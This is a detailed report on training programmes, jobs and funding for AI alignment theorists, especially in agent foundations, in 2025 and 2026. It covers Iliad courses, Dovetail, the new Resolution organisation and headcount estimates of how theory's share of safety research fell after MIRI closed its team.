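Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, includes infra-Bayesianism and uses the mathematics of learning to look for guarantees about how agents behave. She provides a reading list and video lectures, and her trainees choose a project from her list. They usually make one of her existing ideas more rigorous and prove basic results about it. This avoids the problem of asking beginners to find their own questions. But she expects applicants to have proved original theorems, and the typical applicant is a doctoral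 student or postdoctoral researcher. Exceptional fellows could move on to a paid fellowship at CORAL, her research organisation, if it had the money.

She also responds directly to MIRI's change of strategy. She thinks successful governance would only provide more time, and somebody would still have to use that time to solve the technical problem.

The main terms of each route are set out below. AFFINE's month-long seminar in 2026 and the MATS fellowship offered further places.

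| Route | When | Length | Places | Pay or support | Entry level | Agent foundations content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD conferences | Each August from 2024 | About 5 days | About 120 in 2024; 150 to 200 planned in 2026 | Free ticket, travel help by need | By application | One track of five in 2024 |
| Carnegie Mellon conferences | Third in March 2026 | 5 days | About 35 | Not announced for 2026 | By application | All |
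| PIBBSS and Iliad residency | Applications until November 2025 | 6 weeks | Unpublished | $6,000 to $15,000 | Doctoral or above | Depended on mentor |
| Iliad Intensive | From April 2026 | 3 or 4 weeks | 16 in April; up to 30 considered | $5,000 | Strong mathematics | One day in twenty |
| Iliad Fellowship | From June 2026 | 11 to 14 weeks | Unpublished | $6,000 a month in autumn | Doctoral, or a strong Intensive student | Depends on mentor |
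| PrincInt fellowship | June to September 2026 | 3 months | Unpublished | $4,000 a month and housing support | Researchers from other fields | Mainly with Kosoy |
| Dovetail | From autumn 2024 | 10 weeks to a year | 4, later about 4 to 6 | $25, later £30 an hour | Undergraduate to postdoctoral | All |
| AI Safety Camp (Demski) | January to April 2025 | 15 weeks, part-time | 4 | Supervision unfunded | Chosen by mentor | All |

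### Was there more teaching than at MIRI?

Iliad taught far more total hours in 2026 than MIRI did in its best year. MIRI's 2018 summer fellows programme had 30 places and lasted about two weeks, or about 60 student-weeks. Iliad scheduled six Intensives for 2026, totalling 23 weeks of teaching. If each cohort had 16 students, as the first did, that would be 96 people and 368 student-weeks, about six times as much. The true figure could be higher, since Iliad was considering cohorts of 30, or lower if it struggled to fill a course. AFFINE's thirty participants would add to the total.

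The result changes if one counts only agent foundations. Iliad taught it for one day to each of 96 students, or 96 student-days, which MIRI's 30 fellows would have matched in a little over three days. Their fortnight also included reasoning techniques from CFAR and time for research, but it very likely had more than three days of agent foundations. So MIRI probably taught more agent foundations in one summer than Iliad did in six courses. Under the wider definition, which includes four days of each course, Iliad reaches roughly 380 student-days and probably taught more than MIRI. These are rough estimates, and Iliad has said that the content will vary between Intensives.

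Written teaching has improved more clearly. MIRI's reading guide, papers and exercises were still useful, but nobody had assembled them into a course. Iliad published a sequence of notes with prerequisites and worked solutions, which any number of people can use, while places on the course are limited. The claim that teaching became more plentiful is therefore true from 2026 if it refers to mathematical alignment as a whole, but not for 2025, when no comparable course existed.

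The subject widened mainly because a different organisation was now teaching it. MIRI taught the problems that its own theorists worked on. Iliad had included several research programmes since its first conference, and many of its contributors study trained networks. PrincInt has moved in a similar direction, advertising two-year posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto, for work on the mathematics of interpretability. A student who likes theory can now find out in a month which kind suits them. MIRI's programmes offered much less choice, and its students had less reason to leave agent foundations for something with quicker results.

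Mentoring is harder to compare because it depends on who the mentor is. At normal working hours, MIRI's six 2018 summer interns would together have spent about 2,400 hours among experienced theorists. Dovetail's first four fellows had worked about 1,000 hours by February 2025, remotely, under someone who was still learning himself. Its later rounds had slightly more places, and the 2026 round paid better. Iliad's fellowships probably support more people than MIRI's internships ever did, but only some fellows will have a supervisor in agent foundations.

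None of the new routes replaced MIRI's support for local groups, which had let people start learning without moving or winning a place in a program. Someone who cannot travel to London or Berkeley now has better notes to study from, but has to find people to study with without MIRI's help.

### A graduate's path in early 2025 and in late 2026

Consider a mathematics graduate with a good degree, no publications and no contacts in the field. Starting in February 2025, the path would have looked like this:

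1. Read MIRI's papers and exercises, along with forum posts and Dovetail's new explanations. *Gap:* no course put them in order, and nobody checked the student's work.
2. Look for a mentor. *Gap:* Demski's four trainees had started on 11 January, and Altair was keeping his existing fellows rather than recruiting new ones. Unless a place came up elsewhere, for instance at MATS, the student had to wait.
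3. Apply by 1 June for the ILIAD conference in August, and meet some of the people whose work they had been reading.
4. Apply to Dovetail by 15 September for ten paid weeks, with a possible extension to a year. *Gap:* the residency, open until November, required more research experience.

The graduate would have spent at least seven months studying alone and without pay, then competed for about five places. Anyone who needed a salary would have had to study in the evenings.

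In the second half of 2026 a similar graduate had a shorter wait:

1. Work through Iliad's published notes and solutions, starting with the prerequisites.
2. Apply for an Intensive, by 24 August for the October course in Berkeley or by 28 September for the November course in London. The $5,000 would cover much of the cost of a month away, though perhaps not all of it in either city.
3. Choose a speciality. *Gap:* after one day of agent foundations, a student who wants to pursue it has to study the rest largely alone or find one of the few supervisors. Dovetail's 2026 round ended in August and accepted only UK residents, and Kosoy normally takes people with research experience.
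4. Apply for the Iliad Fellowship with a good record from the Intensive. *Gap:* applications for the December cohort, the last announced for the year, close on 19 October. A student on the October course has to apply after two weeks of teaching, and one on the November course before it has begun.

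## Where can theorists find paid work in 2026?

The largest new employer of alignment theorists is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 and within weeks had a grant of up to $160 million. It has hired Garrabrant and Demski from the old MIRI team, along with Eisenstat and Gillen, so there is an institution for agent foundations research again. But Resolution does not plan to hire beginners, and most other employers want theorists to study neural networks rather than agents in the abstract.

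### Resolution and its money

Resolution's founders came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had run a £30 million fund for alignment research, and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applied singular learning theory to neural networks. Geoffrey Irving, the founder who leads the research, was AISI's chief scientist. Daniel Murfet, another founder, had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported the launch on 15 June, when the organisation was still called Sequent. Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it changed its name two weeks after launching because a friend and former colleague had started a formal verification company called Sequent about a month earlier.

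In its launch post, Resolution argues that AI companies' alignment methods work but give little insight into when they will fail. It wants principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in training will also behave well where its behaviour is hard to check. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare once some quantity, such as the amount of data, is large enough. Theorists have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks either. It hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions, then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can.

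Resolution's founders think each of their approaches may fail, so they want to pursue several at once. They listed five areas of interest: scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves), learning theory, heuristic arguments about what a network has learned, game theory, and the personas that language models adopt. Agent foundations is one of three topics under game theory. Resolution planned to cover only some of the areas at first, depending on who joined, so readers of its June launch post couldn't count on it to employ agent foundations researchers.

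Resolution announced its grant on 9 July, according to *Resolution*, a profile of the organisation on the job site Simplify. The funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The base grant alone would have funded MIRI for 14 to 20 years at its 2019 to 2023 rate of spending.

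Resolution will spend it much faster than that. In June, Resolution was aiming for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff after its first couple of months. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff* advert describes an organisation growing to more than 60 people in six months.

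Resolution also pays far more than theorists are used to. Its advert *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists Berkeley salaries from $236,000 to $930,000 across five grades. A strong researcher who can reliably take a well-defined project from start to finish would usually start at $236,000 or $346,000. Remote staff earn less. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing gives $141,000 for the lowest grade of remote engineer, compared with $236,000 in person. Earlier in 2026, Timaeus's *Research scientist and research engineer roles* advertised contractor rates based on salaries of $80,000 to $160,000, plus a premium of about 30%. Resolution has not published what its agent foundations researchers earn. If they are on the same scale, even the lowest Berkeley salary is nearly twice the $10,000 a month that one of Demski's readers had suggested as a full researcher's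 pay.

The MIRI team lost its place when two senior people stopped believing in the work. The new team at Resolution has much more money behind it, but for now Resolution also depends on the confidence of a single funder, Coefficient Giving. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results.

### The new agent foundations team

Jeremy Gillen announced the team after the name change in June 2026 and no later than 3 September. The other members are Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, and the team intends to continue "in the spirit of the MIRI Agent Foundations team". MIRI still listed Eisenstat as a researcher in May, so after his move it presumably has at most one person with an agent foundations background.

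The team has three current projects. One builds on Eisenstat's theory of condensation. Another concerns trust and legitimacy and follows on from Demski's work on tiling agents. Both continue research the members did during their two years without a shared employer. The third is a search for better foundations for game theory and is probably the closest to what the rest of Resolution does.

Resolution wants different kinds of theorist in one organisation, and it explains why with the example of debate between AI systems, which some of its researchers study. A theorist might prove that debate is safe at equilibrium, where neither system can gain by changing its own strategy. But the proof is useless if practical training never reaches that equilibrium. To find out whether it does, game theorists need to work with people who understand how networks learn. Gillen does not say whether his team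 will work on debate.

The host and the team describe the purpose of agent foundations somewhat differently. Resolution expects that some of the field's deeper ideas can be applied to existing language models before there is a complete theory. Gillen wants a fundamental change in how people understand minds, and he worries that researchers who lose their curiosity will drift away from the confusions they most need to resolve. The two aims can coexist for a while. Resolution gives each research director considerable freedom over their area's direction, culture and hiring, although they all report to Irving.

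Gillen also says he is uneasy about joining an organisation that puts so much effort into automating research. The team joined partly to try to speed up its own work with AI, but he does not know how much this will help. He had worried that Resolution might contribute to research that makes AI more capable in general and so leaves less time for alignment. His best guess is that it will avoid this and concentrate on using existing systems. The team still does not want its joining to count as a moral or technical endorsement of everything else at Resolution, which plans to publish some of their future discussions on the subject.

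His view of the larger strategy is close to MIRI's in 2024. He thinks most technical safety work, including his own, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally ranks efforts to delay it above technical research. But he still sees some value in "continuing to chip away" at what alignment will require, whereas MIRI's leaders stopped funding agent foundations research.

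Irving thinks that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to the introduction to the podcast interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. If it does, the team will probably be too late, on Gillen's account. The best reasons to employ the team are therefore that there may be more time than Irving fears, or that AI may greatly speed up theory.

### What does Resolution offer newcomers?

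Resolution said in its launch post that it expects to hire experienced researchers of varying seniority and does not currently plan to recruit people early enough in their careers to need substantial mentorship. It acknowledged that it may "inadvertently have a negative impact on opportunities for this cohort".

Resolution could harm beginners indirectly, because it is trying to hire the few researchers experienced enough to start new groups. Each one who joins could otherwise have led a small organisation with a place or two for juniors. Part of the $160 million also depends on successful hiring, so Resolution has another reason to prefer people who can start work at once. On Irving's timetable, someone who needs two years of training would be ready just as the most important period was ending.

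Resolution also has a drawback, which its founders seem to recognise. They write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people currently learn to do this through long experience and intensive mentorship. They also think that new ideas will become more valuable if AI systems can do more of the routine research, and that healthy sciences depend on contact between generations. They have asked how the field could create something like postdoctoral posts for younger researchers with their own agendas. They say they are talking to organisations that focus on training, and hope that close relations with them will reduce the harm.

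The agent foundations team, however, plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the launch post's policy, because Resolution's directors have substantial autonomy over hiring and the post describes only current plans. But Gillen gives no date, number of places or rate of pay.

The team at Resolution does not appear to have advertised any internships since September, so a newcomer to agent foundations could hope for one but could not yet apply. Resolution's public vacancies in the autumn were for other work. Its *Research Scientist* listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board mentions scalable oversight, learning theory and complexity theory. Resolution also sought an engineer to work with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

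Resolution's new philosophy programme may be the closest fit for a theorist who prefers conceptual work to experiments. Applicants should have a doctorate in a relevant field, such as philosophy or mathematics, or a record of rigorous research, though Resolution encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every criterion. They need not have published on alignment if they can explain why they want to move into it. Resolution preferred applications by 28 September but set no firm deadline. The subjects include what it means for a model to represent one sense of "honesty" rather than another, and which conceptual work, if any, people should leave to AI systems. These are quite different from agent foundations topics such as Löb's theorem, and Resolution wants the programme to connect philosophical analysis to experiments.

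Resolution mentors some people through the MATS fellowship, but not as theorists. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* describes a stream, led by one of the founders, for people who want to recruit researchers, run operations or found organisations. Candidates might have helped a startup grow or spent five years at a leading consultancy. One suggested project is to launch or revamp Resolution's grantmaking or "Fellows program". This suggests that Resolution has at least considered a fellowship, but doesn't show who would be eligible.

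The effect on mentoring is harder to predict. Demski supervised his four AI Safety Camp trainees without funding for the work, and he may have more time for students on a salary than he did when applying for grants. But his new team's projects could take up the time he used to give to outsiders. Garrabrant and Eisenstat had no public list of trainees before they joined, so beginners probably lose less from their move, and could benefit if the promised internships are offered.

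### Other employers

Outside Resolution, there are a fair number of jobs for people who are strong in mathematics, but few are in agent foundations. The table also lists Resolution, for comparison, and the funders that support individual projects.

| Employer or funder | Does it pay for agent foundations? | Does it take juniors? |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution's agent foundations team | Yes | Plans to later |
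| Rest of Resolution | No, other theory and experiments | Not if they need substantial mentoring |
| Alignment Research Center | No, theory of neural networks | Yes, mainly through trial posts |
| Simplex | No, theory of how networks represent information | Unclear |
| AIXI Labs | Closely related theory | Unclear |
| Principia | No, theory of learning in networks | Possibly, on short contracts |
| Fields Institute | No, mathematics of interpretability | Yes, after a doctorate |
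| The Alignment Project | Mostly neighbouring theory | Only indirectly, and closed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Sometimes | Through projects it supports |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Sometimes | Yes, as at Dovetail |

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley is the most promising of these for a mathematician without a reputation. Paul Christiano, who helped refine MIRI's tiling paper in 2012, founded it in 2021. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, then announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director and that ARC would probably grow rapidly over the following few months. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

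ARC tries to explain neural networks' behavior in terms of their internal mechanisms, and wants to use these explanations to detect and correct misalignment. This work is abstract for neural network research. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), written after a two-week visit, mentions ARC's long-standing reputation for being unusually theoretical. But ARC's theorists study systems that people actually train, so a student who wanted to prove theorems about ideal agents would have to change subject.

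ARC usually hires by inviting people for a trial. It wrote on its website in 2025 that most of its team had first come as visiting researchers. Visits then typically lasted ten weeks, the same as MIRI's internships in 2018, and ARC looked for a strong background in mathematics, physics or computer science. In its more recent advert, ARC offers visits of one to three months and expects to invite a third to a half of visitors to stay full-time. Most salaries are between $150,000 and $400,000. Applicants who want a permanent job straight away generally need a visible research record, and all applicants must be able to start by 31 December 2026.

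These are good odds for anyone who gets a visit, but ARC selects people before that stage and does not say how many apply. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board has listed the visits under internships, though ARC uses them mainly to find out whether someone fits. ARC also supervises MATS fellows, so a recent graduate has two ways to reach the same researchers. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, fellows should have a strong mathematics background, and the projects are mostly theoretical.

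Simplex applies computational mechanics to language models, looking inside them for geometric patterns that match the beliefs an ideal predictor would hold. According to its *Research Scientist* advert, the group is growing and wants people who can do rigorous mathematics and also work with real models and data. A theorist who doesn't want to run experiments would be a poor match. Simplex is also hiring senior scientists.

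AIXI Labs and Principia are two newer groups. AIXI Labs studies the ideal agent it is named after, algorithmic information theory, and agents that keep learning indefinitely. It hopes to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence would be dangerous and to develop safeguards based on theory. Its work is probably the closest to agent foundations of any employer outside Resolution, but it is too new to know how many theorists it can support. Principia, in London, is a research programme under Andrew Saxe on mathematical models of how networks learn and generalise. It sought two or three research fellows for six months, with a possible extension. Someone moving from a doctorate could use such a post to enter the field, but would soon be looking for funding again.

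Universities offer longer contracts for less pay. The Fields Institute's two-year postdoctoral posts with PrincInt pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, and applications were due by 31 January 2026. Applicants needed a doctorate but no record in alignment. Fellows study interpretability with tools from physics and geometry. Mathematicians and AI safety researchers supervise them, which makes these some of the few salaried posts in 2026 with mentoring. Returning to an ordinary academic career would also be easier after a postdoc than after two years of unpublished work on tiling agents.

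The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, has advertised for an assistant research scientist to study planning and decisions by agents that see only part of their surroundings. This research is closer to MIRI's old questions than the Fields posts are, but a beginner could not do the job, because it involves leading research and testing new algorithms in experiments.

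### Funders

Theorists who cannot find a suitable employer can apply for a grant. The largest recent source of grants for academics was the Alignment Project, which AISI's alignment team ran before several members left to start Resolution. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million that averaged roughly £450,000. It is closed to applications and unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

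Much of this money went to theory. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces OpenAI's contribution of $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and lists computational complexity, game theory, information theory and cryptography among the subjects. OpenAI says independent researchers should explore ideas that would matter even if today's main methods stop working, which is close to the traditional argument for agent foundations. But The Alignment Project's own questions on learning theory concern trained networks. One is whether networks have critical periods, stages of training when they must acquire an ability or have it permanently impaired. Grants of this size mostly suit people who can already run a project, though a junior theorist would benefit if a grant holder hired them.

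The Survival and Flourishing Fund is more open to agent foundations, as its advisers' interest in Eisenstat's work in 2024 showed. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), by one of those advisers, has a category for organisations that work on mathematics, decision theory and agent foundations. The adviser struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 there were so many good ones that some applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support. Theorists now compete with these larger organisations, and a small group that cannot promise quick results may find it hard to stand out.

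Resolution may eventually become a funder. Its base grant includes a small budget for funding alignment researchers elsewhere and shared services that the field relies on. Resolution has not disclosed the amount. If some of this money went to groups that teach beginners, it would partly make up for the experienced people Resolution is hiring away.

The Long-Term Future Fund has probably been the most useful funder for beginners who want to work on agent foundations itself, because it paid for Dovetail's first fellows. Its $60,000 grant would cover about three months of the lowest salary for a research scientist in Resolution's Berkeley office.

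## Did the number of theory places fall, and did MIRI's exit cause it?

The number of paid positions in agent foundations fell in 2024, and MIRI's closure of its team accounts for most or all of that fall. Agent foundations had already been shrinking as a share of AI safety research for several years, mainly because experimental work was growing so fast. The closure directly removed few if any training places, since MIRI had apparently stopped offering them by about 2020.

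### How the sources define theory

Nobody publishes a yearly census of alignment theorists. The nearest thing is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists 70 technical AI safety organisations with their founding years and numbers of full-time workers. McAleese found the organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their size from their websites. He assigns each organisation to one category. Four are under agent foundations: MIRI, Dovetail, Kosoy's group CORAL, and Orthogonal, a one-person group founded in 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the only organisation under "theoretical AI safety research". Timaeus and Simplex, which apply mathematical theories to neural networks, are under interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally.

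The other source is a yearly survey of research programmes by Arb Research. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), describes theory as "figuring out what we need to figure out, and then doing that". It lists work on agency, corrigibility, AI systems' concepts, and cooperation between AI systems under this heading. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) keeps this description. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) instead describes theory as developing a principled scientific understanding that helps people control current and future systems, and moves cooperation into a new category for multi-agent work.

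Because of that change, a reader comparing the theory sections of 2023 and 2025 would find about 22 full-time people missing, even if all of them were still in the same jobs. That is how many the two main groups working on cooperation had between them in 2023.

### Headcounts in the yearly reviews

The first two editions estimate how many people work full-time in each area:

| Research area | 2023 | 2024 |
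|---|---|---|
| Testing what models can do | About 63 | Over 100 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | About 80 | Over 100 |
| Cooperation between AI systems (two groups) | 22 | 11 to 60 |
| Causal models of agents | 4 to 8 | 1 to 10 |
| Goals defined entirely in mathematics | About 3 | 1 to 10 |
| Concepts that different minds share | About 2 | 1 to 10 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 |
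| Dovetail | No separate estimate | 2 |

The experimental areas were clearly much larger. It is harder to say whether theory grew or shrank, because the 2024 edition mostly gives ranges. Eight theory programmes outside cooperation have estimates for both years. Together they had 23 to 27 people in 2023 and between 9.5 and 63.5 in 2024, so the number could have halved or doubled.

The reviews also do not measure what happened to MIRI's own team. The theory section of the 2023 edition has no entry for the team, though Garrabrant and Demski were still working. The 2024 edition puts "MIRI Agent Foundations" in its "graveyard", a list of inactive projects, and adds that some members continue to work on alignment elsewhere.

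For 2025 the review also counts published outputs. Its theory section has 65 of the roughly 800 papers and posts listed, or about 8%. Ten of these are in agent foundations and four are in tiling agents, which has a separate entry. Sparse coding, a single interpretability method, has 44. Output counts are a poor measure of the number of researchers, since a theorist may spend years on a problem that yields one paper. The data also contain mistakes. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and someone from AE Studio, a company in the review, complained that none of the three titles listed for it was a real publication.

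### How a share can fall while the number holds steady

McAleese's list allows a longer comparison. The figures below add up the organisations that existed at the end of each year, or in September for 2025. The wider definition of theory adds ARC, Timaeus and Simplex to the four agent foundations groups.

| Year | Agent foundations | Wider theory | All technical safety | Agent foundations share | Wider theory share |
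|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12 | 12 | 134 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 2022 | 17 | 21 | 386 | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| 2023 | 18 | 30 | 522 | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 2025 | 8 | 22 | 604 | 1.3% | 3.6% |

On the wider definition, the number of theorists rose by one between 2022 and 2025, from 21 to 22. Three new groups added eleven people (eight at Timaeus, two at Simplex and one at Orthogonal), and the closure at MIRI removed ten. Over the same period the rest of technical safety grew 59%, from 365 people to 582, so theory's share fell from 5.4% (21/386) to 3.6% (22/604). Keeping the 2022 share would have required about 33 theorists.

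A newcomer looking for a supervisor cares mainly about the number of theory places, which had hardly changed. Theory's share is a better guide to what other people in the field will be discussing, and perhaps to how strange they will find the decision to work on theory.

These figures are rough. McAleese gives one size for each organisation rather than one for each year, so the table counts five people at Dovetail from 2022, although it did not recruit its first paid fellows until autumn 2024. Altair, who leads it, put its average size in 2024 at two. If Dovetail is left out of 2022, the wider count rises from 16 to 22, but the share still falls, from 4.2% to 3.6%. The total for 2022 is probably too high as well, because McAleese's estimate at the time was about 300. A lower total would make the earlier share larger and the decline steeper.

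A more serious problem is that agent foundations is small compared with the errors in the count. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that his organisation had about 18 technical staff, not the ten in McAleese's table. That difference of about eight is as large as the entire agent foundations workforce recorded for 2025. The same commenter pointed out, and McAleese agreed, that the analysis counts people at AI safety organisations and misses many who do such work elsewhere.

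### Training places, and the question of MATS

Outside MATS, the number of known trainee places in agent foundations rose after the closure, from very few. Dovetail's first round, Demski's AI Safety Camp project and AFFINE's seminar together had 38 places, not counting Iliad's broader courses. Small projects from before 2024 may have left fewer records, so the real increase may have been smaller than it looks.

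MATS could outweigh all of these, because it is the largest training programme in alignment. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year to expand. Its first autumn cohort runs for ten weeks from 28 September, and fellows receive $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing. MATS says it welcomes technical researchers without machine learning experience, which should help mathematicians.

A larger programme does not necessarily have more places for theorists, however. The two tracks MATS added in the autumn were for biosecurity and founding organisations. But Demski and ARC have both offered theoretical projects at MATS, and the 2023 review lists MATS among the funders of Kosoy's agenda. MATS evidently supported some theory both before and after MIRI closed its team.

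It is impossible to say whether the total number of theory places across all programmes rose or fell without knowing how many agent foundations mentors each MATS cohort had from 2022 onwards and how many fellows each mentor took. Knowing a few of the mentors is not enough, because one extra MATS stream could offset the loss of a small programme such as Dovetail's.

### Which explanations fit the timing?

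The closure in June 2024 cannot have caused a fall that began earlier. By McAleese's figures, agent foundations' share of technical safety fell from 9.0% in 2019 to 3.4% in 2023, even though the number of people in it rose from 12 to 18. Most of the decline in its share therefore came before the closure. At least five other things could have contributed.

**Language models made experiments easier.** This explanation fits the timing best. McAleese's interpretability category had 122 people in 2025, and every organisation in it dates from 2021 or later. The 2023 review says of theory that "this used to be all we could do", because researchers once had no capable systems to examine. It said interpretability probably had enough people, but acknowledged that it offered newcomers an easy way in and plenty of ready-made projects. People who wanted to do agent foundations still had to find a problem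 to work on first.

Language models may also have made older theory look out of date. The Alignment Forum edition of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) recalls people saying that safety theory based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, had become less relevant. It points out that newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 rely on more reinforcement learning than their predecessors, so that judgement may have been premature. Cheap experiments explain theory's falling share better than they would explain a fall in the number of theory places, because many of the new experimenters were probably never going to become theorists.

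**People expected AGI sooner.** The effect of this is hard to separate from the effect of MIRI's exit, because it was also MIRI's main reason for leaving. Suppose a mathematics student tried GPT-4 in 2023, concluded that there was no time for theory, and went into policy the following year. The student's move would coincide with MIRI's exit without either having caused the other.

Many people did go into policy. McAleese estimates that non-technical AI safety work grew from about 100 people in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while technical work only doubled. In November 2023, seven months before MIRI parted with its theorists, that year's review was already calling 2023 the year of governance and advocacy. In 2024, according to the following year's edition, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made governance research its top recommendation, replacing technical safety research, which had been first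 for four years. That advice would have drawn people away from experiments as well as theory. Shorter forecasts also did not push everyone in the same direction, since Iliad gave them as a reason to train people faster.

**Funders preferred experiments.** They gave experimental groups far more money. For 2023 and 2024, the review found publicly announced funding of $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda, $60,000 for Dovetail and $55,000 for the project on mathematically defined goals, a total of $238,000. It found $1.7 million for ARC and about $10.3 million for FAR, which does a lot of experimental work on robustness. FAR received about 43 times as much as the three small theory projects combined.

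But a large gap could equally mean that few theorists applied or that they asked for little, so it is not evidence that funders had become less willing to support theory. Comparing years does not help, because the reviews' figures are inconsistent. The 2023 edition lists over $438,000 for the project on mathematically defined goals, but the 2024 edition lists only $55,000 for 2023 and 2024 together.

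**The collapse of FTX** is a weak explanation for theory's smaller share. The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange, which failed in November 2022, had been major donors to AI safety, but experimental groups lost the same donors. In McAleese's list, agent foundations gained one person in 2023, with the arrival of Orthogonal, when it should have shrunk if the loss of money had hit theorists especially hard. Ten technical organisations founded that year have 136 workers between them, although 50 of these are at the UK's AI Security Institute, which the government funds. Independent theorists may also have lost grants, which a count of organisations wouldn't show.

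**MIRI had already stopped training people.** Its last known summer fellows programme took place in 2019. Someone who would have attended in 2020 or 2021 might have been ready for a research post by about 2023, so the loss of the programme should have reduced the supply of theorists before the 2024 closure. The counts cannot confirm this, because they do not distinguish new researchers from established ones.

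Some evidence suggests that work around MIRI was already winding down. The LessWrong copy of the 2023 survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, lists "MIRI youngbloods" in its graveyard and refers readers to a project of Hebbar's. The entry for that project lists Kwa, Barnett and Hebbar as past members, gives an estimate of about two people still working on it, and mentions a postmortem. However, the graveyard also includes logical inductors, and Demski, one of the people who knew logical induction best, was still building on it in 2026. A listing there therefore doesn't show that all work on a topic had stopped.

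### The posts lost at MIRI

The direct effect of the closure is the easiest part to estimate. McAleese's table shows 8 people in agent foundations in 2025 out of 604 in technical safety, or 1.3%. If MIRI had kept its ten researchers, the table would show 18 out of 614, or 2.9%. The closure thus removed more than half of the salaried posts and more than halved the share of technical safety that agent foundations still had after years of growth elsewhere.

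On the wider definition, which counts mathematical work on neural networks as theory, the closure looks more important to the trend. Theory's share had recovered slightly in 2023, to 5.7%, mostly thanks to Timaeus, but fell to 3.6% in 2025. With MIRI's ten it would have been 5.2%, so the closure explains most of the decline after 2023. For agent foundations alone, a larger part of the decline came earlier.

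Both calculations depend on the figure of ten, which may be too high. MIRI's announcement did not give the team's size, and McAleese's entry covers all of MIRI's technical research. At least Garrabrant and Demski kept working, but the table has no line for them after 2024. It lists two other researchers, Stephen Byrnes and Roman Yampolskiy, individually, and listing the former MIRI members the same way would have made the loss look smaller. The team lost their MIRI salaries, and with them some security and time for mentoring, but fewer than ten people left research.

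Resolution's agent foundations team has since created five positions, half the number that McAleese records for MIRI. None of them existed in 2025, so students who graduated that year faced the full reduction in positions.

### Did MIRI's loss of confidence put others off?

The closure may also have affected people who had never worked at MIRI. Soares and Yudkowsky had helped create the subject, so a student or donor could reasonably take their withdrawal of support as expert advice against it. This effect could be larger than the loss of ten positions, because it could reach everyone who was thinking of entering the field.

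MIRI's loss of confidence is also harder to date. The closure can't have caused anything before June 2024, but the founders' pessimism could have, because it had been public since 2021 at the latest. If a student gave up on theory in 2022 after reading Yudkowsky, that was an effect of MIRI's loss of confidence.

In one online argument, a commenter used the pessimism this way, writing that MIRI's leaders had enough experience for their judgement to count against technical safety research in general, and that MIRI had stopped funding it entirely. The second claim went too far, since MIRI's communications team said in 2024 that some alignment research continued. The person who replied agreed that MIRI's own former research was unlikely to produce much, but remained optimistic about other theory, including singular learning theory and the study of shared concepts. If many newcomers reasoned like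 the second person, some would have chosen groups such as Timaeus over agent foundations. But these were only two people, and neither said that MIRI had changed their choice of work.

Kosoy's agenda is a small test of how much others depended on MIRI's support. In 2023 its listed funders were MIRI, MATS, Effective Ventures and Lightspeed, and it had two full-time researchers. A year later the review no longer listed MIRI, and the agenda had three researchers, with money from EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA. MIRI's withdrawal did not stop the work or deter other donors. Part of the replacement funding was indirect, though, because ARIA was paying Kosoy for work on Guaranteed Safe AI, a related programme that seeks quantitative guarantees about what AI systems will do.

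Funders also backed theory elsewhere after June 2024, with ARIA funding Dovetail and Coefficient Giving funding Resolution. The visible decisions all favoured theory, but none of the lists would include a donor who read MIRI's announcement and turned down an application, or a student who never applied.

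## Is it still worth training people in agent foundations?

MIRI's announcement in June 2024 that it was leaving agent foundations research started an argument about whether the work deserved support. A student deciding whether to spend several years learning the field faces much the same questions, and the decision has become harder now that AI systems can prove new theorems.

### Who would do the research during a halt?

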